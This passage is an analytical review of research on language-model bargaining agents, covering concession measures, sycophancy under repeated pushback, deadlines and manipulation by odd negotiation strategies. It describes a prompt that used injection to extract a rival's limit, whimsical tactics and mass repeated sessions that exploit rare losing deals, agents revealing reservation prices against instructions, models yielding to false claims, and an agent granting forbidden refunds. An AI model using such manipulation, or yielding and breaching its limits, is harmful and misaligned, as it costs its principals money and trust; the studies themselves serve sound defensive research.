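where T is the number of turns. The steep part of the curve lasts about 1.32/|a| turns. In a five-turn session with a at 1, it covers about a quarter of the session and the index is 0.74. With a at 0.27, it covers almost the whole session and the index is 0.02. A high value therefore means a short burst of concessions, and a low value means movement spread across the session.

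Human buyers and sellers had indices of 0.64 and 0.72, and their median price was $230,000, halfway between the two limits. When GPT-4.1-mini played the buyer, its index was 0.008 in conversation and 0.04 when the sides exchanged only numbers. Shah and colleagues interpret this as over-compliance and a tendency to yield too early.

The prices do not support that reading, because the seller gave ground. It moved from an anchor of 228,000 dollars down to its reservation price of 225,000. That was both the buyer's anchor and the median deal price, so the buyer captured the entire surplus. Sellers running on GPT-4.1-mini often revealed their reservation price early, against their instructions. A buyer that hardly moves can still get a very low index value, because the index measures how movement is spread over time, not how far the agent moves.

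The typical deal was therefore the worst the seller could get without taking a loss. Nothing in the set-up made the buyer unusually forceful, so it seems more likely that the seller gave away its position than that the buyer wore it down.

The fitted measures also need caution because the sessions were short, averaging between about five and six turns. A curve with four adjustable parameters can fit that few offers closely even when its shape means little. The median prices are easier to trust, and in conversation they were all below the human midpoint: 225,000 dollars for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, 226,300 for o4-mini and 228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano.

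Shah and colleagues also varied each side's bargaining power by changing how good its alternatives were and how much time pressure it faced. When the prompt left out details of the house and nearby sales, GPT-4.1-mini settled at a median of $225,000 in all six scenarios. When the prompt included those details, the median rose to between $230,000 and $233,800. The details therefore affected the price more than which side was weak. Someone comparing two such medians without knowing the prompts could mistake the effect of the details for a difference in resistance to pressure.

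The paper also concludes that better models do not bargain better. Its four models are too similar to support such a broad claim, and Liang and Xu's results suggest the opposite about losing deals. The disagreement is smaller on how the surplus is divided, because Qwen3-Max was a poor seller despite being a flagship model.

### When prompts tell agents to push

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for which people deliberately wrote forceful agents. Participants submitted prompts for bargaining agents, and each prompt faced every other one in both roles. In a preliminary round, 254 prompts bargained over a used table, and in the main round, 197 prompts bargained over a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The July 2025 version covers 180,098 sessions, and MIT Sloan (2026) has since announced the paper's publication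 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences between agents came from their prompts rather than their models. In the table sessions, where a failed session counted as zero, the agent with the weakest prompt gained an average of 3.46 dollars over its outside option, and the agent with the strongest gained 61.29. The share of sessions that ended in a deal ranged from 9 to 96 per cent. The average across agents therefore understates how well a small model could hold its ground with the right instructions.

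Vaccaro and colleagues used another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, to score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant friendliness and empathy, while dominance meant pursuing one's own interests firmly and forcefully, for example by opening high or citing an alternative offer. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the prompts, and those ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's.

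Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves. They also had longer conversations, and longer conversations were more likely to end without a deal. Warm agents did better on every main measure, including how often they reached a deal. Average deal rates were 75 per cent for the table, 68 for the chair, 69 for the employment contract and 63 for the rental. These rates were well below the 98.9 per cent in the supply-chain experiment, although the tasks, models and prompts all differed. When one agent pushed hard, the other often failed to agree rather than giving in.

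This is the best evidence here about a counterparty that presses, but it is correlational. Participants chose their own wording, so forceful prompts may have differed from warm ones in other ways, such as how carefully participants instructed the agent to calculate. Participants also knew that the scoring rewarded short sessions and a good impression on the other side. The average gain over the outside option was positive even for the weakest prompt, but some individual deals may still have been worse than the outside option.

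Inject+Voss, one of the best prompts at claiming value, used prompt injection, which means writing a message that the other model treats as an instruction. The message got the counterpart to reveal what it would be willing to offer. When the counterpart later proposed something worse, the agent asked "how am I supposed to do that?", a question recommended by the negotiation writer Chris Voss. Such an agent needs little persistence to win concessions because it has obtained private information.

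In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports that Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, thinks warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other treats it badly. A forceful counterparty would then cause fewer failed sessions and might keep more of the gains.

A failed session also loses the counterparty less if it can start again. In the office chair example, where the surplus is 40 dollars, a forceful purchasing program that gains 30 dollars when it succeeds, but reaches a deal in only half its sessions, averages 15 dollars per session. A friendlier program that gains 22 dollars in three quarters of its sessions averages 16.50. If each could reopen failed sessions at almost no cost until it got a deal, with the same chance of success each time, the forceful program would gain nearly 30 dollars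 and the friendlier one nearly 22.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several language models and specially built Bayesian programs in games with more than two players. The Bayesian programs gained the most, using aggressive proposals that the other players often rejected. Vaccaro and colleagues tested only one-off negotiations, so forceful agents in their competition bore the full loss whenever a rejection ended a session.

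## Do more rounds, longer transcripts or faster messages add pressure?

By the fortieth round of bargaining over the office chair, the shop's agent has faced forty demands, rereads about 8,000 tokens before each reply, and may have been negotiating for an hour. Any of these could make it more likely to give in. All three increase together in an ordinary session, so finding more concessions in longer sessions doesn't show which of them caused the concessions, or whether any did.

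### Why long sessions mislead

Sessions often run long because the two sides disagree. Suppose half of the shop's buyers could pay 80 dollars for the chair and the other half only 50. The richer buyers settle at about 60 dollars in round three, and the poorer ones at about 45 in round nine. The agent bargained no worse with the poorer buyers, who would never have paid 60, but a plot of price against length would make each extra round appear to cost the shop 2.50 dollars. Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that longer conversations more often ended without a deal has the same weakness, since disagreement could have caused both.

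Measuring the acceptance rate in each round, among sessions still open, avoids this problem only if the sessions are alike. Suppose half of a firm's agents have a 20 per cent chance of accepting a bad offer in any round and half have a 2 per cent chance. In round one, the average is 11 per cent. By round twenty, nearly all the agents in the first group have accepted, and the average among the rest is about 2.4 per cent. The agents seem to have become firmer, although none of them changed. A rising rate is more informative than a falling one because this sorting pushes the rate down.

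### A counterparty in a hurry

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, removed some of the confusion by using a counterparty whose rules they fully knew. In their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, a formula sets the counterparty's prices and a language model only puts them into words. Thirteen models each bargained in the same 1,800 sessions of at most ten rounds.

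In a third of the sessions, the counterparty had higher urgency than usual, while the reservation prices followed the same pattern as in ordinary sessions. Urgency, u, runs from 0 to 1. If the counterparty has a neutral stance and the target agent has not yet conceded, the counterparty moves about 0.12 + 0.28u of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer. A purchasing program that opened at 30 dollars with a limit of 80 would next offer about 36, 41 and 46 dollars at zero urgency. At full urgency, it would offer about 50, 62 and 69 dollars and accept the shop's offers more readily.

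These sessions test whether a target agent can profit from the other side's impatience. A tireless counterparty is as patient as possible, so the sessions provide little evidence of how well agents withstand one.

One of the benchmark's counterparties comes closer to deliberate pressure. It writes negative, pressing messages and concedes less as the target agent concedes more. Most agents earned less against it than against any other counterparty. It also followed a tougher pricing rule, so its messages may have contributed little to the lower earnings.

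Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of wording better by comparing counterparties that used the same pricing rule, one whose messages reflected its stance and one whose messages were neutral. All thirteen models kept less of the surplus when the messages were revealing, by between 0.9 and 6.3 percentage points, though for four of them the difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think the agents conceded too much to warm messages and handled pressing ones badly. The effect was small compared with the differences between models, whose average share of the surplus ranged from 19 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 69 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

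Losing deals were very rare. Each model faced 600 sessions in which no price suited both sides, so any agreement would have hurt its principal. Twelve models made no deals in these sessions, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one.

The agents also had to estimate the counterparty's limit, urgency and stance in every round. For all the frontier models, the errors stayed flat or grew as the session went on. The agents did not seem to be learning about the other side from repeated refusals, which could have been a rational reason to concede late. Selection could explain part of this pattern if the sessions still open in round ten were those with the hardest counterparties to read.

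### Freight offers that never retreat

The freight system that Nguyen and colleagues built is designed to produce concessions as rounds pass. The target agent is a broker hiring a trucking firm (a carrier) to move a load. A formula sets every offer according to the round number, and if the broker uses a language model at all, the model only puts the offers into sentences.

The formula sets β, the shape of the concession curve, to 3 divided by the percentage gap between the broker's lowest rate and its target rate, so the broker bargains more firmly when the gap is wider. With a gap of 1 per cent, β is 3 and the broker yields early to secure the truck, while at 10 per cent β is 0.3 and the broker holds out.

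The broker's pricing software may also change the target during a session. A recalculated curve could then produce an offer below the last one, which carriers treat as bad faith. To avoid this, the engine finds the point on the new curve that matches its last offer, rounds up to the next whole step, and continues from there. If its last offer is already above the new target, it repeats that offer, so a broker that has offered $1,015 when its target falls to $1,010 keeps offering $1,015.

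A carrier facing this engine can wait without ever getting a worse offer. Nguyen and colleagues included scripted carriers that barely moved until round seven and then conceded quickly. The broker saved 67 per cent of its price range against these carriers and 81 per cent against cooperative ones, and it reached a deal every time with both. The stalling carriers did better partly because the formula kept raising the broker's offers, so their success does not show whether persistence sways a language model.

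In 105,000 of the study's 115,125 simulated sessions, one formula bargained against another, with no language model involved. The engine never retreated, but it closed slightly fewer deals than the older formulas, 65 per cent against 66 to 72. The paper's conclusion says that the engine had the highest agreement rate of any strategy when margins were narrow, at 68.4 per cent, but its results give 72.3 per cent for a fixed rule that yields early.

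Nguyen and colleagues also let GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, choose the broker's prices in 2,250 sessions. The model closed 69.6 per cent of its deals and the engine 64.4 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model saved less on each deal, 64 per cent of the price range compared with 69 per cent for the engine. It did much better than the engine against the two toughest scripted carriers. One opened near the top of the price range, dropped its price once and then hardly moved. The model reached a deal with this carrier in 61 per cent of sessions, compared with 24 per cent for the engine. The other carrier barely moved at all and then walked away, and the model reached a deal with it in 33 per cent of sessions, compared with 4 per cent for the engine.

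The model's instructions offer a simpler explanation for that than pressure from a stubborn opponent. The prompt included an instruction to concede more aggressively as the deadline approached and a warning that losing a load costs more than paying a slightly higher rate. A note before each reply gave the number of rounds left. Every session had the same ten-round cap, so there were no shorter or longer versions to compare. The model also didn't raise its offers steadily. It lowered its previous offer an average of 2.64 times per session, perhaps partly because its target kept changing.

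In another 6,750 sessions, the engine bargained with carriers that ran on the same language model. Carriers with a hardliner's instructions struck a deal in 53 per cent of sessions, compared with 4 per cent for the scripted hardliners, and the broker saved more on those deals. This happened even though the prompts gave the carriers explicit limits on concessions and a round at which to walk away. A simple script may therefore be a better choice than a language model told to be stubborn when someone wants an immovable counterparty.

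### Repeated disagreement, turn by turn

None of these bargaining studies varies only the number of rounds. Experiments on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy, come closer to doing so, but they do not involve bargaining. The model defends a fact or a judgement, has no reservation price, and is not risking a principal's money.

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one language model play a user who keeps insisting on a false claim, for example that traffic lights detect cars by weight. The conversation ran for up to 25 turns and ended early if the target model asserted the false claim as its own view, which the researchers call a collapse. By turn 25, the four commercial models had collapsed on 65 to 97 of 100 questions with a false premise, and on 20 to 62 of 100 questions built around a stereotype.

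Those totals can only rise with more turns, because a model that has collapsed stays in the count. The counts below are calculated from the published totals for the false-premise questions. For each stretch of turns, they show the number of collapses out of the conversations in which the model had not yet collapsed when the stretch began. They exclude questions that the model got wrong from the start.

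| Model | Turns 2–5 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 11–15 | Turns 16–20 | Turns 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45 of 94 | 42 of 49 | 3 of 7 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42 of 92 | 26 of 50 | 9 of 24 | 5 of 15 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39 of 97 | 20 of 58 | 8 of 38 | 2 of 30 | 2 of 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23 of 98 | 20 of 75 | 8 of 55 | 5 of 47 | 7 of 42 |
| Olmo-3-7B Instruct | 20 of 63 | 13 of 43 | 10 of 30 | 7 of 20 | 3 of 13 |

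Pressure seems to build up on Gemini. It collapsed in about half of the open conversations during turns 2 to 5 and in 86 per cent of them during the next five turns, although the questions on which it collapsed most easily had already dropped out. Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 40 per cent in the first stretch to 7 per cent in the last, perhaps because the remaining questions were the ones on which it was surest. For most of these models, collapse was no more likely on a later turn than on an early one, and long conversations produced more collapses mainly because they had more turns.

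Even Gemini's jump may have come from better arguments rather than repetition alone, because the simulated user had to bring a new argument every time and could adapt it to the model's last reply. What the user said clearly mattered, since DeepSeek's collapse rate by turn five fell from 50 to 20 per cent when Tang and colleagues replaced the adaptive user with fixed scripts and kept the same number of turns. When they kept the adaptive user but restricted it to four tactics, the rate was 33 per cent.

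DeepSeek and the other targets weakened their position most often in turns that used an emotional appeal (44 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for plain disagreement). The simulated user chose its own tactics, though, and may have appealed to emotion when the target was already wavering.

When the researchers could read a model's reasoning, they often found the correct answer there even though the model gave the wrong one. This happened in 50 to 89 per cent of the collapses examined, depending on the model and the type of question. A bargaining agent might likewise note its reservation price in its reasoning and then accept a worse offer. If so, a check in ordinary software would protect the principal better than another reminder in the prompt.

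In the debate setting of SYCON Bench, an older test that *FIGS* (2026) describes, the model argues for an assigned position and the user answers with the same sentence of disagreement in all five rounds. *FIGS* criticises the scoring because a model that stands firm against empty pressure gets the same mark as one that ignores good reasons. Bargaining has a similar difficulty, since a repeated low offer may be empty pressure or honest information about what the buyer can afford.

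More turns can also reduce yielding. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn pressure on models that answer questions about images. Multi-turn pressure multiplied the odds that a model would yield in its written reasoning by about 2.4 on pathology images, but lowered those odds on the other sets of questions. Grok 4.2's odds of yielding were about 41 times higher when the pressure came in a single turn.

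### What a longer transcript contains

A transcript of forty demands also contains forty refusals by the target agent. The model rereads those as well, and they could steady it.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured this steadying effect for a single earlier answer, using moral judgements and arithmetic rather than bargaining. They took a conversation in which a model had already answered, added one line of pushback and asked for the answer again. A matched version left out only that line, so the difference between the two is the effect of the pushback. The comparison is needed because models sometimes change their answers without any pushback, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did about 26 per cent of the time in one arithmetic condition.

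On moral questions where a model wavered, an earlier verdict in the transcript cut the rate at which it changed its answer to about half the rate expected from independent answers, or to roughly 40 per cent if the verdict came with an explanation. But once the user disagreed, the explanation added only about 3 percentage points of protection on average. So a shop's agent may hold firmer because of its own past refusals, though longer refusals may not help much when the buyer pushes. We can't infer the effect of forty earlier answers from the effect of one.

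The *SPINE* results for Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, give a rough way to separate the effect of repeated demands from that of transcript length. To fit the model's input limit, the researchers showed it only the ten most recent turns. After ten turns, the demands continued but the text it saw stopped growing. About a third of the remaining conversations still collapsed in each of the next two stretches, roughly the same rate as before, so a growing transcript was evidently not necessary for collapse. The comparison is imperfect because the limit also removed the model's original, correct answer from view.

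Transcript length could also matter because the reservation price usually appears only once, at the start of the instructions. After forty rounds, it is one sentence among 8,000 tokens, most of them haggling. A model that gave less weight to distant text would then be less likely to stay within its limit, even if the counterparty had sent only small talk. Repeating the limit just before each reply would be an easy way to test for this and guard against it.

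### Clock limits and turn limits

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, studied time limits in bargaining directly. GPT-5.1-chat-latest played both a hiring manager and a job candidate, who had four, five or six minutes to negotiate a package of terms such as salary, bonus and start date. Each message used up time at the pace of human speech, 150 words a minute.

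When the prompts gave the time limit only at the start, the agents reached a deal in 12 of 300 sessions. When each incoming message also began with the number of seconds left, they reached a deal in 97 of 300. Under a limit on messages instead of minutes, they agreed in 98 to 100 per cent of sessions, even with only five messages. The agents that ran out of time had exchanged enough messages to settle, since sessions in that condition averaged 6.7.

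The countdown barely changed the combined value of the agents' first offers. But with it, the odds that an agent accepted an offer of a given value, under a given deadline, were more than six times higher. Telling an agent how much time is left can therefore make it more willing to accept. This mostly helped in this experiment, because the usual failure was a missed deal, and the results do not show that either side conceded too much.

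Putting the line "Deadline approaching—act with urgency" before every message led to more deals than the countdown did, even though the line didn't say how much time was left. Repeating the original limit in every round helped much less, raising GPT-5.1-chat-latest's deal rate from 2.3 to 6.7 per cent. Telling the same model to estimate the remaining time raised its rate from 1.7 to 35.7 per cent, but GPT-5-mini did slightly worse with that instruction.

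Other models varied widely. GPT-4.1's deal rate rose from 45 to 72 per cent with a countdown, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost no deals in either condition. Only five of the ten comparisons showed a clear difference.

Sessions averaged 471 words, so long transcripts cannot account for the missed deals. Sehgal and colleagues do suggest, as one untested possibility, that models pay less attention to an early statement of the deadline as the dialogue grows. The same concern applies to the reservation price.

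The urgency line worked, and it reached the model only as text at the start of the other side's message, so a counterparty could type such a line itself. A purchasing program might claim in every round that its offer expires in two minutes. Sehgal and colleagues gave both agents the same cue, so their results don't measure how much one side would gain by inventing a deadline for the other.

### Does machine speed add pressure?

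Time affects a language-model agent only through text, such as a timestamp or a countdown, or through software that enforces a deadline and ends the session. A counterparty that replies in a tenth of a second therefore doesn't put the agent under strain by speed itself, as it might a person.

Speed can still change how many rounds fit into the time available. In one hour, two people who take five minutes per round can complete 12 rounds, while two programs that take ten seconds per round can complete 360. If the shop's agent had a fixed 1 per cent chance of accepting a losing offer in any round, it would accept one in about 11 per cent of the 12-round sessions and 97 per cent of the 360-round ones. The extra rounds would cause the additional losses, so the shop could prevent them by capping the number of rounds, whatever the speed.

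A fast counterparty cannot create those rounds alone, because it has to wait for the target agent's replies. In the deadline experiments, when the prompt gave only the initial time limit, the small model Qwen3-8B closed 31 per cent of its deals with reasoning off and none with reasoning on. With reasoning on, it wrote about 2,500 tokens of reasoning for each message, and time ran out after very few turns. A slow agent can lose good deals, but it also gives a persistent buyer fewer chances to press it. A shop could deliberately limit those chances by delaying its agent's replies.

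Long, fast sessions also cost the shop far more than a buyer running a ten-line script, who pays almost nothing. The shop's model rereads the growing transcript each round, so if each round adds 200 tokens, it would process about 13 million tokens over 360 rounds. At 2 dollars per million, that is 26 dollars, well over half of the 40-dollar surplus on the chair. The shop could refuse every bad offer and still lose most of what it hoped to gain, which is a good reason to let its agent walk away.

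Speed also affects the principal. Between a manager's fifteen-minute checks, people might complete three rounds of bargaining and programs ninety. If an acceptance binds the shop immediately, she learns of a losing deal after it has happened. Holding each acceptance for an hour so that someone can review it would remove most of the buyer's advantage from speed, but would also slow sales. When several buyers compete for the same chair, answering first may also help a buyer beat rivals, but this puts no pressure on the seller.

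### The missing experiment

None of the studies cited here keeps the number of rounds fixed while varying the messages sent to a bargaining agent. Such an experiment could use the chair and the shop's reservation price of 40 dollars. The purchasing program would always end by offering 36, and only the earlier rounds would differ. In one version, it would repeat the same sentence and price each round. In another, it would keep the price but give a new argument for it each round. In a neutral version, it would send only remarks about delivery or stock until the last round, when it would make its demand. A further version would have a single demand after one long, irrelevant product description, to match the length of the transcript without the repeated rounds.

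If these sessions ran freely, the selection problem would return, because the softest agents would accept early and drop out. The replay method that Huang and Zhang used avoids this because every transcript reaches its assigned length. The experimenter writes transcripts of different lengths, such as 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 rounds, in which the agent has refused every demand, and then samples the next reply many times from each. The agent's past replies would have to match as closely as possible across versions, because earlier answers can themselves keep a model from changing its position.

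The choice of price matters too. Huang and Zhang found that a mildly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on moral questions where the model was nearly undecided than on those it always answered the same way. An agent might refuse 36 dollars every time and still waver at 39.50, so the test needs both prices. An offer of 41 dollars would be a useful contrast, since accepting it late might be sensible.

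The wording of the repeated message also needs care. Huang and Zhang compared lines that assert the opposite view with lines that only question the answer, and the models most affected by one kind were not reliably those most affected by the other. In bargaining, "36 is a fair price" and "Are you sure you can't do better?" might sway different agents, so a study that repeated only one could rank the agents wrongly.

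If agents accepted 36 dollars more often as the text grew longer in every version, including the one with the product description, length would be the likely cause. If acceptance rose only with new arguments, persistence would matter mainly as a way to deliver them. If it rose with the identical sentence but not with the neutral remarks, that would be the first clear sign that repetition alone makes an agent more likely to accept.

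Acceptance rates may be low, so the experiment needs many samples. Distinguishing a rate of 1 per cent from 2 per cent takes about 2,300 replies per condition. Testing four versions at five lengths, with one model and one price, would take 46,000 replies, and the input would cost about 280 dollars at 2 dollars per million tokens.

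## Mass repetition: rare losing deals and many parallel sessions

A counterparty that fails to persuade the shop's agent in one session can open another, so it can profit from a mistake that the agent makes only once in several hundred sessions. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, which Microsoft Research published in May 2026, gives some idea of how rare such mistakes are.

### Thirty thousand odd strategies

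Earlier tests of this kind had relied mostly on attacks that people designed by hand. Huang and colleagues wanted attacks that people would not think of. When they asked a language model for manipulative bargaining tactics, it produced textbook ones, such as an extreme opening price. So they gave the model Wikipedia articles and had it turn their contents into tactics. They used 2,500 articles and collected about twelve tactics from each, for a total of roughly 30,000.

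The articles ranged from game theory and marketing to Soviet history and ancient trade routes. An article about Aboriginal Australians, which mentions rising seas cutting off populations, led to a buyer that says it is stranded on "Zero Cash Island" and offers 5 dollars as a rescue boat. An article on activation functions, which are formulas inside neural networks, led to a buyer whose wallet "mathematically cannot increase payment beyond $3 per bean." Another buyer cites a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that caps the price at 2 dollars.

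Each strategy became a set of instructions for a buyer agent, which bargained with one seller agent for up to five turns. The seller starts with ten coffee beans and values each at 4 dollars. The buyer starts with 30 dollars in cash and values each bean at 8 dollars. Each side's final score is its cash plus the value of its beans. If the buyer buys five beans at 6 dollars each, both sides gain 10 dollars. If it buys all ten at 2 dollars each, the seller loses 20 dollars and the buyer gains 60, as much as it would gain from six of the five-bean deals.

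Huang and colleagues first ran 1,000 sessions with GPT-5 (GPT-5.1, according to a note in the study) on both sides and no special strategies, and none ended in a losing deal. They then gave the GPT-5 buyer the odd strategies and ran thousands of sessions. As the seller, Gemini 2.5 Flash made losing deals in 0.2 per cent of sessions, GPT-5 in 0.5 per cent, and Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in 17.1 per cent. In some of its losing deals, Qwen3-4B lost nearly everything it had.

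If GPT-5 had a 0.5 per cent loss rate without the strategies, the chance of 1,000 sessions with no losing deal would have been less than 1 per cent. The strategic buyers therefore probably caused GPT-5's losses. The evidence is weaker for the other two sellers, because Huang and colleagues published no baseline for them. Qwen3-4B might make many losing deals with an ordinary buyer, as GPT-4o-mini did in Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiment.

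### Why the odd messages may have worked

Huang and colleagues report that the models handled familiar hard-bargaining tactics well. Faced with extreme openings, staged concessions or appeals to authority, the models held their price, identified the tactic in their reasoning, or made a counter-offer without conceding. A "take it or leave it" demand often failed, but agents accepted the same low prices when the demand came with a strange story.

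The researchers hypothesize that this happens because the tricks recorded in training text are mostly ones that work on people, and human testers look for attacks they can imagine. Tricks that fool hardly any people would therefore seldom appear in training, and a model that has learned to be helpful would play along with them.

The experiment did not test this hypothesis. The study gives no loss rate for familiar tactics, and familiar and odd tactics overlap, since a fake treaty is also an appeal to authority. The buyer with the capped wallet claims it cannot yield, like the obstinate bargainers in Abreu and Gul's model, and that claim gives a rational seller no reason to take a loss.

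The variety of the strategic sessions may also have mattered more than their oddity. The baseline sessions covered a narrower range of conversations, scoring 0.85 on a measure of shared wording (where 1 means complete overlap), compared with 0.47 for the strategic ones. The strategic buyers may also have asked for prices below 4 dollars more often. A useful control would be a buyer that plainly offers 2 dollars, in wording as varied as that of the strategic buyers.

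Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a follow-up, tested newer models as buyers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even against ordinary sellers, each of them gave up nearly all the surplus. Explicit advice to bargain hard for the user raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 but barely improved GPT-4.1's. When the sellers used manipulative tactics, both odd and conventional, the buyers that stayed in the negotiation did about as badly as before, since they already had little surplus left to lose.

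A summary by Microsoft lists appeals to authority among the tactics these agents were vulnerable to, which casts doubt on the earlier impression that models resist such appeals. The benchmark is less informative about losing deals, because a buyer scores zero whether it pays exactly its reservation price or more. Each task is also a separate encounter, so the benchmark does not test a counterparty that comes back.

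### From one session to hundreds

Suppose every session has the same chance p of ending in a losing deal, and the sessions are independent. The chance that n sessions all avoid one is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one losing deal is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Seller | Losing deals per session | Chance of at least one in 100 sessions | Sessions needed for a 50% chance | Sessions needed for a 95% chance |
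|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% | 18% | 347 | 1,497 |
| GPT-5 | 0.5% | 39% | 139 | 598 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% | almost 100% | 4 | 16 |

These figures come from arithmetic on the published rates. Huang and colleagues did not test what happens when one buyer repeatedly reopens sessions with the same seller.

With the token counts and prices assumed earlier for the office chair, a five-turn session would cost about 0.6 cents. Getting the first losing deal from GPT-5 would take 200 sessions on average, or 1.20 dollars. Long instructions and written reasoning could make that ten times higher. The buyer would still profit if it got ten beans for 2 dollars each, because that deal earns it 50 dollars more than an even split. A losing deal at 3.90 dollars a bean would be worth much less to the buyer.

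The buyer doesn't need to cancel any purchases either. It can offer 2 dollars in every session, refuse every counter-offer, and settle for an ordinary deal if the seller never accepts. But if many sessions run at once, two might succeed and leave the buyer with more beans than it wants. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026), a study of automated purchasing, deals with a similar problem when a buyer sends agents to several different sellers. It uses a program called a commitment manager that completes at most one binding purchase. A buyer could use the same kind of program for parallel sessions with one seller.

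### When a pooled rate misleads

GPT-5's 0.5 per cent is an average over many strategies. Suppose 1 per cent of the strategies work half the time and the rest never work, which gives the same average. A buyer that picks one strategy at random and repeats it 598 times then has about a 1 per cent chance of success, while a buyer that picks a new strategy at random for each of the 598 sessions has a 95 per cent chance. A buyer that already knows a working strategy needs only five sessions for a 97 per cent chance. A search that learns from each session's profit could find such a strategy much faster than random picking.

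Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, state the general rule for repeating the same request. If request u succeeds with probability p_u, the average chance of at least one success in n attempts is

E[1 − (1 − p_u)^n] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^n,

where E is the average over requests and p̄ is the average of the p_u. When requests differ, using the pooled rate overstates the chance of success.

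The error can be large. In *The Retry Tax*, the independent researcher Huang (2026) reanalysed repeated runs of a coding agent that solved 59.7 per cent of its tasks at the first attempt. If every task had been equally difficult, four attempts would have solved 97 per cent. The four attempts actually solved 70 per cent, because most of the tasks left after the first attempt were ones the agent could rarely do. Each newly solved task cost 70 cents at the first attempt, about 3 dollars at the second and about 10 dollars at the fourth.

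A buyer that repeats one strategy faces the same diminishing returns. In the example above, a single failure halves the chance that the buyer has picked a working strategy, so it should try another.

Losing deals can also cluster. If the seller's software always picks the most likely token, repeating a message will usually produce the same reply, so extra sessions add little. A faulty update to the seller's model could cause hundreds of losing deals in one day and none for the rest of the month. For a given average rate, this clustering lowers the chance that a buyer finds at least one losing deal in a fixed number of sessions.

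Clustering does not change the expected number of losing deals, which is n × p. At 0.5 per cent, a shop should expect 50 losing deals in 10,000 sessions, as long as it meets a similar mix of strategies. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies the same multiplication to unsafe answers and reports that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in the failures expected at scale.

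Further runs could show whether a few of Microsoft's strategies work reliably or many work occasionally. If each of the 30,000 strategies had run once, a rate of 0.5 per cent would mean 150 losing deals. Running those 150 strategies another hundred times each would take 15,000 sessions, and the input for one side would cost about 90 dollars at the price above. If most of the repeats failed, luck would explain most of the original successes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly recommends that agent tests separate variation between runs of one task from differences between tasks.

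### Tests that send the same request again

Tian and colleagues measured the effect of repeated requests directly, though the requests involved files, refunds and software packages rather than bargaining. A small model on a user's device decides whether to carry out requests from a larger model in the cloud. Each session contains ten requests, and the small model should not carry out the seventh, which might be a refund above the approval limit that no manager has approved.

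In some sessions, the third request closely resembled the forbidden seventh request but was legitimate, for example a large refund that a manager had approved. Granting it was correct, but it made the model more likely to grant the forbidden one later. The researchers sent the same request ten times, each time in a fresh session. With the look-alike present, the most affected model granted the forbidden request in at least one of the ten sessions in about three quarters of cases, more than four times as often as without it.

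The pooled formula would have predicted an even higher figure. In the main experiment, the most affected model, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, granted the forbidden request in 53 per cent of single sessions with a look-alike. If every case carried that risk, ten sessions would almost always produce a violation. The two figures come from separate measurements, so the comparison is rough, but the gap suggests that the model resisted some requests much more reliably than others.

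A buyer might exploit the same weakness by first asking for a discount that the shop offers and then for one that it doesn't. Whether this would work in bargaining is unknown. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87 per cent of the look-alike's effect in every model tested, so a shop might benefit from putting the minimum price beside each product in its agent's instructions.

In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a language model runs online stores for a simulated year and buys stock from the same suppliers many times. A supplier's lowest acceptable price for a product stays the same, so a buyer that remembers its best past price can start the next negotiation from that price. In 8,647 repeat purchases from honest suppliers, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of pushing prices down as the year went on.

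The roles are reversed here, because the language model is the one that returns and programmed rules set the supplier's prices. Each message also uses half an hour of the buyer's simulated working day, which discourages hundreds of attempts. Still, the result suggests that repeated access alone does not lead a language model to exploit it. To do so, a buyer may need separate software that keeps records and chooses the next attempt.

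None of the studies cited here lets a counterparty run many sessions with one language-model seller and keep the best result. Some repeat the same bargaining task (Shah and colleagues ran a hundred sessions per model), but they report typical prices, not what a buyer could gain by choosing among the sessions.

### Why a good average hides the risk

Suppose the coffee seller gains 10 dollars in 99.5 per cent of sessions and loses 20 dollars in the rest. Its average gain is 9.85 dollars, 15 cents less than if it never made a losing deal. But if a buyer refuses every profitable deal and accepts only the losing one, the seller gains nothing from hundreds of sessions and loses 20 dollars in the last.

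An average is less revealing here than pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that pass^k equals p^k when attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p. A seller that avoids a losing deal in 99.5 per cent of sessions would then have a 61 per cent chance of avoiding one throughout 100 sessions and a 5 per cent chance throughout 598. The chance of at least one losing deal in k sessions is 1 minus pass^k.

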